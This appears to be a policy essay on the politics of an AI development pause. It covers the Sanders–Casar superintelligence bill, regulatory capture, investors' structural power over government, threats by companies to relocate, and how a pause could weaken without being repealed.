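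These cases are not a random sample, and well-known clauses tend to be ones that lasted. They still fit Baumgartner and colleagues' main finding quite well, because in most of them the side that needed action from Congress lost.

### Two defaults in the Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains both a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations and would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

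That condition would reverse the industry's usual interest in delay. After Dodd-Frank, banks benefited whenever regulators missed a deadline. Under this bill, every month the department spent hiring and arguing over drafts would prolong the pause. AI companies might become the loudest supporters of funding the department well, or at least of staffing it quickly.

An administration that disliked the pause could end it without going to Congress, by filling the jobs quickly and issuing weak rules. This worry is realistic because President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Opponents in Congress could also refuse to fund the department, but that would prolong the pause unless they repealed it at the same time.

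After the pause ended, each company would still need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, Stan reports. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If the department didn't act on an application, the company would have to wait, but a department friendly to the industry could approve every application.

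The permanent ban looks safer, since only a new law could remove it. But its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, define superintelligence in their summary partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Companies could dispute whether a given model fits that description, so the ban could lose much of its effect without a vote in Congress.

### The democratic case for expiry dates

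In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after 19 years. He argued that the power to repeal a law was not enough, because factions, bribery and other obstacles could stop a majority from using it. An AI pause could likewise remain in force after most voters had come to reject it, because 41 senators can block most bills as long as the Senate keeps the filibuster.

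Expiry dates also address Romano's complaint about laws passed in a hurry, because they force legislators to look at newer evidence. They can make a pause easier to pass, since a nervous legislator may accept a five-year pause but not an open-ended one. And they would reassure people who, like Barnett, fear a pause that never ends.

Madison replied in 1790 that laws with expiry dates would cause uncertainty and fierce struggles each time the date approached. He thought people could show their consent to an old law by leaving it alone. Defenders of a pause can add that an expiry date gives power to a minority too. The same 41 senators could block an extension that most voters wanted, and so could the leaders of either chamber by not holding a vote. An expiry date therefore changes which minority can prevail but doesn't in itself make the process more democratic.

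Whether a pause should expire or continue if Congress does nothing depends on which mistake is worse. If a pause lasts too long, people go without new medicines and cheaper services, and some die as a result. If it ends too early, and the risk is as high as the pause's supporters fear, the mistake may be irreversible. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will reasonably want the pause to expire unless Congress renews it.

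A legislature could get most of the benefit of an expiry date without letting a pause end by accident. The law could require both chambers to vote on the pause every three years, with no filibuster, and keep it in force until they did. The pause would end if majorities in both chambers voted to end it, but not because a single senator objected, the calendar was crowded, or lobbyists privately persuaded the leaders who decide what comes to the floor.

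## How a regulator could come to serve the firms it restrains

Officials who can end a pause by certifying that AI is safe enough could side with the companies without taking a bribe. They may depend on the companies for information, hope to work for them later, or come to agree with them. Political scientists call this regulatory capture, although people also use the term for almost any decision an industry likes.

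### What counts as capture

Under the stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say what the public interest requires, specifically enough to be proved wrong, and show that policy moved away from it. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and that its actions explain much of it.

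Few accusations of capture meet this standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission because, he said, the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it got older. His letter shows only what he expected, though scholars have quoted it for decades as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a proven case, but they have doubts even about that.

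The airline board protected established companies from competition, which is the kind of capture Stigler had in mind. Carpenter and Moss call the opposite kind "corrosive" capture, in which the industry gets officials to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. They think most plausible cases of capture in recent decades are corrosive. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

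Paused AI companies would mostly want corrosive capture, but a leading developer might achieve both kinds at once. If it persuaded the agency to adopt its own safety tests as the standard for resuming, it would probably pass first, and its rivals would stay paused until they caught up. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that dominant technology companies often promote their own practices as standards because competitors will struggle to meet them.

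Capture is also a matter of degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if it isn't. Suppose a banking rule and an AI pause each have benefits worth 100 and costs of 40. If capture destroys a quarter of the banking rule's benefits, the public still gains 35 on balance, so the capture is weak. But if capture lets one of four leading developers carry on, it could destroy 80 of the pause's 100, leaving the public 20 worse off than with no pause. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, but a pause may be more exposed to it than most regulation.

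### How companies influence officials

Regulators often have to rely on companies for information. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration let the company's employees do much of the certification work. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about a flight control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

A company can also mislead a regulator without saying anything false. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests of a new method for controlling its models, and the method works in 10 of them. The developer reports only those 10. If the agency believes there were no other tests, the method will look excellent, because a method that works half the time would pass ten tests in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

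**Jobs after office.** In 2011 Meredith Attwell Baker left the Federal Communications Commission for Comcast, about four months after she voted to approve its merger with NBCUniversal. Carpenter and Moss think capture is plausible in such cases but not proven.

Studies of many officials are more informative. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to companies that later hired them. But when Ed deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, they mostly found the opposite. The prospect of a private job seemed to make the average lawyer tougher, perhaps because winning cases impresses employers.

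Officials can absorb an industry's views without expecting any reward, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture. The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and one of its district managers told investigators that almost all his inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms. But Christopher Carrigan, whose study Moss and Carpenter summarize, found that voters and legislators had also pushed the agency towards the industry's side and given it aims that were hard to reconcile.

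Carpenter and Moss count a change in officials' outlook as capture only if companies set out to cause it. Under their definition, a regulator could sincerely adopt the industry's view, and harm the public as a result, without being captured.

**Budgets and appointments.** Companies that can't persuade an agency may have more success with the politicians who fund and staff it. According to Moss and Carpenter, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably changed how the federal mine safety agency enforced its rules, beyond any influence from the industry.

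Congress can also weaken an agency by underfunding it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US limits on exports of AI chips. Those limits often had bipartisan support, but as of early 2025 the bureau lacked the money to enforce them properly and faced a possible budget cut. This isn't necessarily capture, because Congress underfunds many agencies without industry pressure.

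### What experts saw in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts which of these channels companies were using. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. None of the interviewees then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels that came up most often.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
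|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which risks and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics, through funding or access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or choosing favorable ones | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

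Interviewees described agenda-setting that included telling officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they know far more than anybody else. As an example of information management, one expert noted that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

Two experts separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI Act that would have covered the company.

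Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors, which came up in only three interviews. One expert dismissed the idea that regulation would be a barrier to entry in a business where a single training run can cost billions of dollars.

These counts show which channels experts had in mind but don't measure how well each one works. They are also nearly three years old, from a time when nobody was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The experts could only guess how companies would treat a regulator, and several expected more officials to move into industry once there was one. Since then, AI companies and their investors have put large sums into elections, so somebody should repeat the interviews.

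### Who regulators hear from

US agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before making the rule final. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analyzed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 to test whether businesses have more influence than other commenters. It found that only business comments influenced the final rules, and that businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

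Some earlier studies found little sign of such a bias. Even if the bias is real, it isn't capture on the strict definition, because some of the changes businesses asked for may have been improvements. The comments also differ a lot in quality. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while well-resourced groups sent enormous comments, apparently to prepare for later lawsuits.

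Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found that businesses cite less technical evidence than other organizations do in comments to federal agencies about AI. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 agencies. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass mailings, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

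Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites and were not reliably more likely than other organizations to cite their own work.

This is good evidence that businesses don't dominate the written record with research. But their trade associations, which often speak for the same industry, cited far more laws and government documents than the businesses did. The study also couldn't measure what regulators did with the comments, since many of the proposals haven't led to rules. For a pause, the study's main limitation is that it could count only what commenters chose to put in writing. The most important evidence would be test results from frontier models, and a company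 that wants to hide a bad result would leave it out of its comments.

### A pause agency in its third year

An agency running a pause would have to decide whether a model falls under the ban and whether safety is good enough to resume. If the ban is a simple cap on computing power, the agency can make the first decision mostly by counting chips and hours. Deciding when to resume is much harder, because the agency would depend on the paused companies for most of the expertise and evidence. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has shown that in complex industries, this kind of dependence can tilt decisions in companies' favor even when officials are doing their best for the public.

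In its first year the agency would probably hire many people from the AI companies, since few others have trained a frontier model. Dickinson cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies and in 2025 found "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise". If 20% of the staff left each year, about half of the original team would remain after three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The companies would want to hire the people who had written the definitions. Some officials, though, would have a reason to prolong the pause, because their jobs would end with it.

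A new president could also replace the agency's leadership, as happened at the bank regulators in 2017. The mine safety study suggests that this could affect enforcement even if the companies did nothing.

As with the department in the Sanders and Casar bill, companies would have reason to want the agency funded, but not evenly. They would benefit most if the office that certifies safety got plenty of money and the inspectors who look for secret training runs got very little. A legislator who checked only the total budget might think the pause was being enforced well.

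How much the agency knows by the third year depends partly on what the pause covers. If it stops only large training runs, company researchers keep learning and the agency may fall further behind. If it also stops research, as Lifland wants, the agency has time to catch up, which regulators of fast-moving industries rarely get. Universities could help, but they lack the computing power to study the largest models, and many rely on AI companies for funding or access.

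So the agency might have to rely mainly on the work of the companies' own safety teams when deciding whether to let AI development resume. That work could be honest and even correct. But an official who doubted it would have little other evidence, and would have to explain to Congress why the agency was ignoring the best evidence available.

### Capture by other groups

Ball, who wrote his paper as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, thinks AI companies are only one of the groups that would try to capture an AI regulator. Schools, health care providers, lawyers, banks and media companies could lose business to AI, and a central regulator would give them a single place to lobby for slower development or less useful products. He also observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

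If Ball is right, capture could make a pause last too long, because a profession that expected AI to take its income would have no reason to stop defending the pause once the danger had passed. Pressure from both sides might partly cancel out, but the result would match the evidence on safety only by coincidence. The two sides would also often care about different decisions. Lawyers would fight over whether a chatbot may give legal advice, but most would ignore a dispute about how to count training operations. Ball's objection therefore seems stronger against a general AI regulator than against an agency that only runs a pause.

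Ball instead proposes that the government license several private bodies, which would compete to certify developers that sign up voluntarily. In return, the developers would get protection from some lawsuits. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the idea would be hard to combine with a pause, because paused developers would all prefer the certifier most likely to let them resume.

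### Safeguards and their record

People who assume capture is inevitable have been wrong before. When the Federal Radio Commission refused in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasters, every major group, including listeners, supported the decision. Scholars long treated it as a favor to the existing stations, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. If some agencies resist capture better than others, we should be able to learn from them.

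Having its own expertise seems to help an agency stay independent of the firms it regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three public health agencies with the federal bureau that regulates gun dealers, and thought that scientific competence was one reason the health agencies were more independent. One of them, the Food and Drug Administration, lets companies run their own drug trials, but a company normally has to notify the agency before testing a new drug on people. A regulator could likewise require AI developers to register every safety test before running it, so that the company in the earlier example couldn't hide its ten failures.

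Independent testing has caught companies that fooled the regulator. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official laboratory tests because their software recognized the tests and cut emissions during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found much higher emissions when they drove the cars on ordinary roads, and US regulators exposed the fraud in 2015. The researchers could get hold of the cars, but outside testers of an unreleased AI model would need a legal right of access.

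Many American states pay for an office that argues on behalf of households when a utility wants to raise its prices. Daniel Schwarcz studied consumer programs like these and concluded that they work best when the advocates have expertise, legitimacy and a common purpose. A public advocate for AI might lack a common purpose, since the people Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. An advocate whose only job was to argue against each proposed loosening of the pause would have a clearer purpose.

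Limits on later employment have a weaker record, partly because they often restrict lobbying rather than the job itself. Ethics rules stopped Baker from lobbying her old commission for a time, but not from taking the job. A pause agency could forbid its senior officials to work for any paused company for several years after they leave. It would then have more trouble recruiting from those companies, unless it paid former officials well during the ban.

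Courts can strike down a decision that lacks evidence, as the law professor Elizabeth Magill points out, but only if someone with the right to sue brings the case. A company the agency turned down could easily show that it had lost money. Members of the public might find it much harder to challenge a decision to resume, because US courts usually require a specific injury and the added risk would fall on everyone. Congress would need to address this imbalance when it wrote the law, as far as the Constitution allows.

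White House review of major rules is a more doubtful safeguard. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz think OIRA, the office that does the reviews, is hard to capture because it deals with every industry. But Simon Haeder and Susan Yackee found that lobbying OIRA can work and tends to favor businesses, which usually want weaker protections, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*.

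Keeping companies at a distance also has drawbacks. Reiss (2014) argues that a close relationship with industry can give an agency better information, improve compliance and prevent unintended consequences. A pause agency could get some of these benefits by stationing inspectors inside the companies, while leaving the decision to resume AI development to people who have never worked with those companies.

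Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, could also check whether the regulator had been captured. ProMarket supports a proposal by Senator Sheldon Whitehouse to have them investigate capture. An inspector general could compare each decision with the conditions written down before the pause began, and with a log of the agency's meetings with companies. The findings would provide evidence to support a public accusation of capture or help honest officials answer one.

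## Dependence on AI investment and threats to move abroad

Even an official who has never been lobbied may loosen a pause because she expects it to reduce employment and tax revenue. Political scientists call this structural power, the influence business has because governments depend on its investment. Limits on lobbying, campaign money or officials' later careers would not reduce this influence.

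### Power without lobbyists

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of this dependence in *The Market as Prison* (1982). Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, explains the idea with the minimum wage. Doubling it overnight might please many voters, but no party does it, because employers would cut jobs or move away and the same voters would suffer. A government can't order companies to invest or hire. It has to give them reasons to, and a policy that removes those reasons automatically reduces investment and hiring.

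The sociologist Fred Block had reached a similar conclusion in 1977, in an essay since reprinted as Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Governments need a healthy economy, he argued, because taxes and borrowing depend on it and because voters turn against leaders who preside over a slump. Private investors largely determine how healthy the economy is, so they have a veto over policy even if they never think about politics. Block described what tends to happen when a reforming government wins an election: investors sell the currency, prices rise, the government brings in controls, and companies stop investing in response. Eventually the government gives up its program or loses power. Each investor only has to look after his or her own money, so conspiracies against the government are "basically superfluous", and lobbying, which Block compared to icing on the cake, only adds to the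 power investors already have.

Structural power therefore has no free-rider problem. A company that cancels a data center because of a pause does so to save its own money, and the cancellation puts pressure on the government anyway. Woll (2016) compared bank rescues in several countries during the 2008 financial crisis and found that differences in lobbying did not explain how generous the rescues were. The financial industry had the most structural power where it stayed collectively inactive and left the government to bear the burden of the rescue.

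### Why it is hard to see

A government that never proposes a pause may fear losing investment, or it may think a pause is a bad idea, and its silence doesn't show which. In *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson add that companies' public positions are a poor guide to what they want, because companies often ask only for what they think they can get.

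Lindblom's theory also has trouble explaining why market economies differ so much. Governments often adopt policies that most businesses oppose, so critics say the market must constrain governments very loosely. Hacker and Pierson answer that structural power varies, mainly with how easily investment can go elsewhere. Structural power also works only as a signal. A government can see from falling investment that something is wrong, but not what to do about it, so companies still need lobbyists to argue for a particular remedy. And the signal is mixed when a policy hurts some companies and helps others.

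They tested this on the American welfare state. Before the 1930s, state governments made most social policy, and each feared that employers would move to a cheaper state. The Great Depression shifted the decisions to Washington. Employers could not easily leave the country, so they had to rely on lobbying instead, in a hostile political climate, and in 1935 Congress passed the Social Security Act. Employers later softened parts of it, but its framework survived. Fear of losing investment evidently mattered less once the decisions moved to Washington, though the Depression also changed many other things.

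Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural power and bank bailouts*, compare the American and British bank rescues of 2008. They conclude that the US government had power over its large banks, though many people see the American rescue as proof that banks run the country's politics. In October the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, told the heads of nine large banks to accept government capital whether they wanted it or not. The banks couldn't defy their regulators because their future income depended on the American market. HSBC was based in London but did most of its business elsewhere, so it could refuse to join the rescue that the British government preferred. American taxpayers shared in the recovery of strong banks as well as weak ones, while British taxpayers got stakes only in weak banks and lost about £10 billion on one of them.

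The comparison covers only two countries, but it gives a useful way to identify which AI companies to worry about. They are the companies that could do without the country imposing the pause, and they may not be the biggest.

### How much of the economy rests on AI

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, with business investment rising at a 12.7% rate and investment in computers and similar equipment at 37.4% (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*). That would be a little over a third of the third-quarter rate, close to the one-third that PYMNTS reported in August (*AI Now Responsible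 for a Third of US Economic Growth*, 2026).

Such estimates can mislead because the United States imports many of its chips. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company buys $10 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10 billion, and GDP doesn't change. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that the two roughly cancelled out in the third quarter. His figures don't separate the construction of data centers and power stations, which mostly employs people in the United States. A pause that stopped chip purchases might therefore do more direct damage to Taiwan and South Korea than to the United States, but stopping construction would put Americans out of work.

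Growth also depends on the change in spending, not on its level. The six largest cloud companies were on course to spend over $850 billion on AI in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, according to a Bloomberg analysis summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026). If they spent the same amount in 2027, that spending would add nothing to growth. If they went back to the 2025 level of about $465 billion, the drop of $385 billion would equal just over 1% of US annual output, before subtracting imports and spending in other countries. That is enough to turn slow growth into a recession, but not enough to cause a depression on its own.

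Share prices may matter more to voters. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies that made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. His list is broad. It includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment, and it counts the whole value of companies that also sell products unrelated to AI. The Bloomberg analysis of more than 70 pension funds found that about 44% of their share holdings, worth $610 billion, were in technology. People spend more when their savings grow, and the economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, thinks stock gains have been driving the growth in consumer spending. A fall in AI shares could therefore soon hurt shops and restaurants.

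### The sell-off after the midterms

The elections of November 3, 2026 showed how investors react to the mere prospect of regulation. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and the governorship of Texas, an important state for data centers (IANS's *AI rout prompts KOSPI to tumble below 5,000 after US midterm elections* (2026)). Two days later, the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, was on track to lose more than $2 trillion. Investors worried that the new Congress would slow data center construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity expected to open in 2028.

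South Korea's main index fell 5.28% that day (Park, 2026, *KOSPI tumbles as Democrat sweep fuels AI infrastructure concerns*) and another 6.02% the next (Park, 2026, *Black Friday*). Two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, account for nearly half of that market. The new Congress would not meet until January, so investors were selling in response to a policy that didn't exist yet, much as in Block's scenario.

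But it is hard to say how much of Thursday's fall in share prices was about regulation. US shares had risen the day after the election, and Yonhap's *Seoul shares sharply down late Thursday morning* (2026) attributed the gains to investors welcoming the new Congress. AP's *AI chip stocks drag Wall Street toward worst day* (2026) blamed Thursday's fall partly on high borrowing costs. A Korean analyst quoted by Park doubted that projects already under way would face major delays, and Korean drugmakers rose because investors expected the Democrats to favor cheaper medicines.

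Share prices can also fall without investment falling, and a government can tolerate a bad week on the stock market if companies keep building. If leading Democrats drop their plans for a data center moratorium in 2027, some people will attribute it to the market and others to lobbyists, and probably nobody will be able to prove either explanation.

### Who gets blamed for a recession

A pause could be blamed for a recession it didn't cause. The United States has gone into recession about once every six or seven years since 1945, which is a chance of roughly 15% a year. At that rate, there would be a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of a recession starting in the first three years of a pause, even if the pause had no effect on the economy.

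The real risk of a downturn is higher, because a pause could also cause one. Baker thinks AI shares are a bubble that leaves the economy vulnerable. If he's right, they might collapse with or without a pause. But voters who lost money would find it easier to blame a pause than a bubble, because a pause has a date and named sponsors. AI companies could easily claim that the pause had stopped growth, and economists might need years to work out whether that was true.

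A government could lower this risk by limiting the pause to large training runs, which would let much of the construction continue.

### When dependence falls

AI investment also takes resources from the rest of the economy. Baker reports that businesses in some places can't find construction workers, that in the third quarter computers and similar equipment got more expensive at an annual rate of 13.1%, and that investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since early 2025. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributed this to data centers crowding out home building. Expensive mortgages were another cause.

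During a pause that slowed construction, some of these workers and materials would go to houses, factories and power lines. Homebuilders and their customers would gain, so investors' reactions would be mixed. The shift would take time because, although an electrician can change jobs in a week, a lender may take a year to approve a new project. The early months would therefore be the hardest for the government. After two or three years, the economy would have adjusted, and AI companies could no longer threaten to withdraw this investment because they would already have done so.

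AI companies could still promise to bring their investment back. A president facing an election in a weak economy might find an offer to invest hundreds of billions of dollars hard to refuse. Block thought business loses most of its veto in major wars and depressions, when there is little investment left to scare away or the government is directing it. Once the economy recovers, he argued, business regains its veto, and governments keep the reforms that help business and drop many of the others. A pause does little for business in general, so if Block is right, it would be among the first measures dropped.

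His essay explains the general pattern better than the timing. Social Security survived the recovery from the Depression, but it had millions of recipients, and employers had adjusted to it.

### When a threat to move is believable

Companies can also threaten to move their AI work to a country without a pause. To do so, they would need chips, electricity, staff, customers and a government willing to host them.

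An American company can already train a model in a foreign data center from an office in San Francisco, without shipping any equipment, so a pause that covered only American soil would be easy to avoid. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money, the energy and the wish to host large data centers, but they depend on American-designed chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed one company in each country to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors each. Those sales required the department's approval, which a government enforcing a pause could refuse to give.

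Staff could move abroad more easily than a power station, since a leading developer needs at most a few thousand researchers. However, American law can still apply to them there. In October 2022, the United States restricted its citizens and residents, wherever they were, from helping certain Chinese chip factories, and a number of them quit their jobs. A pause could restrict American researchers abroad in the same way, at least those who wanted to keep their citizenship.

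The risk of losing customers is probably the best reason to doubt a company's threat to move. If the country with the pause bans sales by any company that trains forbidden models abroad, a company that leaves to do so gives up all its profit in that country in return for higher profits elsewhere. If the country provides a share *h* of the company's profit, leaving pays only if profits elsewhere grow by more than *h* / (1 − *h*). A company that makes 20% of its profit there, as HSBC might have, needs growth of 25% elsewhere. A company that makes 70% of its profit there needs growth of 233%, even before it pays for the move. Without the sales ban, a company that leaves loses only the cost of moving. A legislature that wants to keep its AI companies should therefore include the sales ban in the pause.

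### Threats companies have made

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in London that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" there if it couldn't. European politicians accused him of blackmail. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and that September it announced an office in Dublin. The EU passed the law in 2024, but the final version did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, a classification OpenAI had opposed. Lobbying by OpenAI, other companies and some governments may have achieved this, rather than the threat to leave.

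California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law on the same subject, and both OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. The veto may have reflected structural power, but it may also have reflected ordinary lobbying or the objection Newsom gave.

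Companies sometimes carry out a threat when it costs them little. Google said in 2021 that it might withdraw its search engine from Australia over a law making it pay news publishers. It stayed after the government softened the law. But when Canada passed a similar law, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023 and had not restored it two years later. News brings Meta little money, so blocking it cost the company far less than leaving Canada would have.

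At least one AI company has relocated to escape government restrictions. Manus, a start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and cut most of its Chinese staff, which made it easier to deal with American investors and suppliers. Meta agreed to buy it that December, and China's commerce ministry then said it would review the deal. Manus built its product on other companies' models and had no large data centers to leave behind, so its move is weak evidence about whether a frontier developer could do the same.

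### Regulation and relocation in other industries

Economists have studied relocation most closely in polluting industries. Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 1995 and found little sign that environmental rules had seriously damaged American manufacturers' ability to compete. Similarly, in a 2017 review, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict rules can reduce trade, jobs and investment in the short run, especially in industries that use a lot of energy, but that the effects are small compared with other influences on where companies locate.

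The effects are larger over short distances. Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson found that American counties under stricter air quality rules got 26% to 45% fewer new plants in polluting industries, since a company could build in the next county instead. Rema Hanna found that the Clean Air Act led the multinational companies it affected to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and foreign output by about 9%. The larger effect between counties fits Hacker and Pierson's point that business has more power over states than over national governments. Few of these companies closed an existing plant and moved it, which suggests watching where companies build next.

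These studies may understate the risk for AI. Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier found that the industries with the highest pollution costs also tend to be the least mobile, which helps explain the small average effects. Software, by contrast, can be moved abroad in seconds. A pause would also forbid the activity altogether, while a pollution rule typically adds a few percent to a factory's costs. But a factory that moves abroad can usually still sell its goods at home, and a pause could bar AI companies that move from doing the same.

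### What the government can do in return

Companies depend on governments too. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued that the government had in effect created a licensing system, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

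None of this required a new law from Congress. The administration did it while AI investment was supporting growth and the president was praising the industry, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Lindblom's theory. Anthropic was in the same position as the American banks in 2008. A company can need years to build data centers in another country, but a government can take its product off the market in days.

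The episode is weaker evidence that a pause would last. The government kept the models off the market for only 19 days, too short for investment to fall or for voters to notice any harm. It also stopped companies from offering finished models but not from training new ones. And the officials who imposed the restriction could lift it without anyone else's approval, so a pause that relied on the same powers would depend on what each administration wanted.

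### China as the place the work would go

House Speaker Mike Johnson's objection that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China is a version of the relocation threat. If the United States stops and Chinese developers carry on, the most advanced work will end up in China even if no American company moves. American politicians would then have to answer for lost military power as well as lost jobs. Threatening to close the American market wouldn't prevent this, because Chinese companies could build advanced models without selling them in the United States.

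How serious this is depends on the length of the pause. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead, and Chinese developers continue at their present speed. They would catch up after nine months of an American pause. If they progressed at half that speed, because they had fewer chips and no new American models to learn from, they would need 18 months. The United States might then lose some of its lead in a one-year pause but not all of it, while a three-year pause would put it far behind. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are disputed. AI companies could bring Congress new evidence of Chinese progress every year, some of it correct.

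An international agreement that included China would weaken the argument, because companies can't play governments off against each other when they all have the same rule. Employers lost power for the same reason when social policy moved from the states to Washington. A treaty wouldn't need every country, because a few places, including the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, control the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. If they and China agreed, a country that wanted to host relocating developers would struggle to equip them. According to Morningstar, the Bank of England thinks the AI boom is supporting growth worldwide, so other governments would lose investment too, but none would lose it to a neighbor.

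The main difficulty is getting China to agree, which Amodei considered very unlikely. Some companies that cite China as a reason not to pause would also have little interest in a treaty that removed that reason.

Even with a treaty, companies could claim that China was cheating. The public couldn't easily judge, because secret training runs are possible and much of the evidence would be classified. Companies would still have a harder case to make than during a national pause, when China could train openly and companies could just point to its latest model. Under a treaty, they would need evidence of a violation, and inspectors could check it.

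## How a pause could weaken without being repealed

A pause can stop working without being repealed. Companies may find legal ways around it, officials may excuse the largest developers from complying, or the technology may advance until the danger comes from activities the pause doesn't ban. Most of these changes need no vote in Congress, and voters may never hear about them.

Political scientists identified several of these routes by studying the welfare state. Most American social programs had survived decades of attempts to cut them, but Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that they protected people less than before, because people faced new risks and the programs had stayed the same. He called this *drift*. For example, Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025, and inflation cut its value by about a third.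 No legislator had to vote for a cut, so voters had nobody in particular to blame.

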